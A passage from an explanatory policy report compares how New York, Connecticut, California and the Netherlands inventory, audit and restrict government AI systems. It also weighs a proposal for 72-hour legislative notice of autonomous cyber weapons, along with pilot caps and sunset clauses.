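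DiNapoli made seven recommendations, including regular audits and better training. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles disputed some findings but agreed to act on the proposed changes. ITS had revised its policy in March in response to the audit, but the auditors correctly predicted that the first inventory would still miss some uses of AI.

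In 2023, state auditors called New York City's approach to AI governance "incomplete and ad hoc". City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that three years later, the city had only partly carried out their recommendations. According to Smart Cities Dive, it had begun some reforms but still lacked requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

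### Connecticut and California

Connecticut and California also require state inventories, but with different triggers and consequences. The State of Connecticut's *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory* comes from a 2023 law that covers every AI system a state agency uses and requires an impact assessment before an agency introduces one.

| State | What triggers the duty | Who receives the information | When | Consequence |
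|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Using AI that directly affects the public | ITS, then the governor, legislative leaders and the public | Every December 30 | None specified |
| Connecticut | Using any AI system; introducing a new one | The state's administrative department, which publishes the inventory | Yearly inventory; assessment before use | An agency may not introduce a system without an assessment, or if its head finds that it would discriminate unlawfully |
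| California | Using or planning to use a high-risk automated system | The technology department, then legislative committees | Yearly until 2029 | None specified |

Connecticut's rule is the strongest on paper because an agency can't lawfully introduce a system just by notifying someone, though the agency still assesses its own system.

How much California's law discloses depends on the definition of "high-risk". Zou notes that the state reported that none of its agencies had used AI in a high-risk way in 2025, despite public controversies over several programs. That report would have given legislators no specific uses to question. Federal agencies also decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, but they publish far more entries, so outsiders can at least dispute how a use is labeled.

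### The Dutch register and the auditors who checked it

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Its entries can include an algorithm's purpose, data, legal basis and risks, and how people are involved in its decisions. A citizen would learn more from such an entry than from New York's short descriptions. But the government did not at first make registration a general legal requirement, and many public bodies left systems out.

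The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government, estimated that gap in 2024. It surveyed 70 government organizations and counted 433 AI systems, only about 5% of which were in the register. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they used. New York has no comparable count, so nobody can say what share of its systems the 19 represent.

In 2022 the Court had examined nine algorithms more closely, including one that predicted where crime would occur and another that checked passport photographs. Six failed at least one of the Court's basic requirements on matters such as privacy, data quality and responsibility. The police, for instance, weren't checking their crime-prediction algorithm for bias. The nine were not a random sample, so the result can't show how many Dutch government algorithms are faulty. But it shows that an auditor can find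 weaknesses an agency would be unlikely to disclose in its own register entry.

It is unclear how many agencies have changed a system because of the register. Journalists prompted one of the clearest changes in 2023, when they reported that nearly all the students who had gone to lawyers after the student-finance agency accused them of grant fraud came from migrant backgrounds. The agency stopped using the algorithm that helped choose whom to investigate, and the government later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. A register might have helped the journalists find the algorithm, but it wouldn't have shown whom the agency was accusing.

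### A proposal for notice within 72 hours

Notice is harder to arrange when the system is secret. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorizing certain autonomous cyber weapons. The rule would cover weapons that can start an attack without a person approving it at the time, if the attack could affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

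The notice would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that the government had identified who was responsible for the system and had weighed the expected harm against the military purpose. The committee could then privately question the technical staff who had carried out the review, and publish a censored summary. Malik and colleagues argue that officials can easily write an empty report but would struggle to maintain a false account under repeated questioning. This is their inference, and they know of no direct test of it.

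They compared six existing oversight bodies to see which could receive such a notice under current law.

| Body | Access to secret material | Notice of a particular current operation |
|---|---|---|
| UK intelligence committee | Yes | No; it can consider an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation isn't ongoing |
| US intelligence committees | Yes | Yes for covert action, but military cyber operations follow other rules |
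| India's defence committee | No legal right | No |
| Germany's control panel | The government must inform it but can refuse | Doubtful; the armed forces' cyber units are outside its remit |
| France's intelligence delegation | Yes | No; the law withholds current operations and the instructions for them |
| Australia's intelligence committee | Yes | No; the law excludes past, current and planned operations |

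They conclude from this that committees with more access to secrets have less power to review operations. In their view, governments accepted committees that could see secrets because the committees promised not to interfere in current operations. The British, French and Australian laws fit this explanation well.

But none of the six bodies combines less access with more power over current operations, as we would expect some to do if there were a real trade-off. India's committee has neither access nor such power, while the American committees have both for covert action. The comparison supports the more modest conclusion that a legal right to see secrets often doesn't include current operations. Malik and colleagues had three copies of a language model repeat the classification, and all three agreed that only the US committees could clearly receive such a notice. This is weaker support than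 agreement among three independent lawyers, because copies of the same model may share mistakes.

The three past operations that they examine give the proposal less support.

- Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program and came to light in 2010, is the best example because the United States has committees that could have received notice. Malik and colleagues write that no congressional committee learned of it before deployment. But American law already required notice of covert action, and sometimes allows the president to tell only eight senior members at first. If the president ignored that duty, he might have ignored a new one too. If he told the eight in secret, some legislative oversight did take place.
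- NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. Russia's parliament did not review it, but that parliament had no realistic prospect of restraining the Kremlin.
- Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to get inside American infrastructure, has the same problem. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that no Chinese institution has a comparable oversight role. They call the campaign AI-driven but give little evidence that AI directed it.

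Only one of the three cases comes from a country that could plausibly have used the proposal. None compares an operation legislators knew about with one they didn't, so the cases can't show that notice would have changed anything.

The US defense secretary must tell Congress within 48 hours about certain sensitive military operations, such as an attempt to kill or capture a particular person, but offensive military cyber operations need only appear in a quarterly briefing. Congress could amend that rule to require a separate notice for each autonomous deployment.

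Malik and colleagues also cite Canada as a model. A minister there can postpone a committee's review of a current operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons and let the review proceed once the operation ends. They would add a duty to notify the committee at the time of authorization. Even so, an autonomous cyberattack can do its damage within 72 hours, so this kind of notice would mainly help legislators decide whether to allow the next attack.

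### Three objections to notice

Agencies may treat notice as paperwork. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) write in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* that federal notices can be both highly technical and "blandly formulaic". An agency could fill in every heading of a New York-style assessment without disclosing anything that would worry a legislator. A shorter form would be harder to fill with boilerplate if it required the number of cases tested, the number of errors and the share of errors that reviewers caught. Somebody would also have to read the completed form. Cohen and colleagues propose a new Office of Government Integrity to oversee the government's technical systems and expose their misuse. Legislators could instead call in the staff who ran the tests for the kind of private questioning that Malik and colleagues suggest.

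Notice may also arrive too late. New York agencies must submit their inventory entries 60 days before publication, so a system first used in November may not appear until December of the following year, almost 14 months later. The original act's 30-day notice would have been much better, but by then an agency would usually have signed a contract, and perhaps trained its staff and reassigned the people who did the work. Legislators would have more influence if the agency told them before it asked for bids. U.S. senators voted on Medicare's prior-approval pilot only after it was running.

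The third objection is that these duties delay useful tools. Cohen and colleagues warn that extra procedure can help well-funded interests and keep people waiting for benefits. This seems right for a translation tool, which shouldn't need the same assessment as a program that can refuse someone an income. The tax department's critics could have asked for a lighter process for software that only corrects arithmetic or picks returns for a person to examine. New York instead repealed the assessment for every kind of system, including those that affect people's benefits.

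### Caps, sunset clauses and approval for new uses

The simplest way to restrict expansion is a capped pilot, which limits how many people a mistake can hurt while the agency gathers evidence. A benefits office might try a new system on 500 applications, have staff decide every case independently of it, and expand its use only if fewer than 4% of the system's results are wrong.

The cap has to allow enough cases to show whether the system meets its target. If 2% of the results in a pilot of 100 cases are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2% and 7%, so the office wouldn't know whether the system met its target. With the same observed error rate in a pilot of 500, the range narrows to between about 1% and 3.6%, which is low enough for the system to pass. An agency that wanted to check each ethnic group separately would need many more cases.

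A pilot can also keep growing without anyone deciding that it should. Its cap should limit the number of people or decisions it covers, and the agency should need a published evaluation to raise the cap. Medicare's prior-approval pilot lacks such a rule, since the agency may be able to add some services or states before the independent evaluation.

A sunset clause ends permission to use a system on a fixed date unless officials renew it. This means supporters have to persuade officials to keep the system, rather than critics having to persuade them to stop it. But the clause is of little use if the evidence arrives after the decision, as it did when Chicago extended its ShotSpotter contract. Legislators could require an independent evaluation six months before the deadline.

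New York's law does contain a sunset clause, but it ends workers' protection against AI in 2028, not permission to use any AI system.

An expiry date for a system that runs an essential service is credible only if the agency keeps enough trained staff to take over. Otherwise, legislators will probably renew even a poor system to keep payments going. Keeping those staff reduces the savings expected from automation.

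Requiring approval before each new use covers systems that are later put to other tasks. Veterans Affairs had already approved its chatbots as general tools when clinicians began using them to draft medical notes, so a rule that applied only to new purchases would not have covered that use. Oakland, California, has a broader rule for surveillance technology. Police need the city council's approval to acquire it and to use it in any way the council hasn't already approved.

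A legislature could let agencies approve low-risk uses themselves and vote only on uses that refuse benefits, accuse people of fraud or send police to a particular address, since it couldn't vote on every prompt an employee types into a chatbot. Under New York's original act, an agency would have had to reassess a system before changing it for a riskier use, but it could then have made the change without anyone else's approval.
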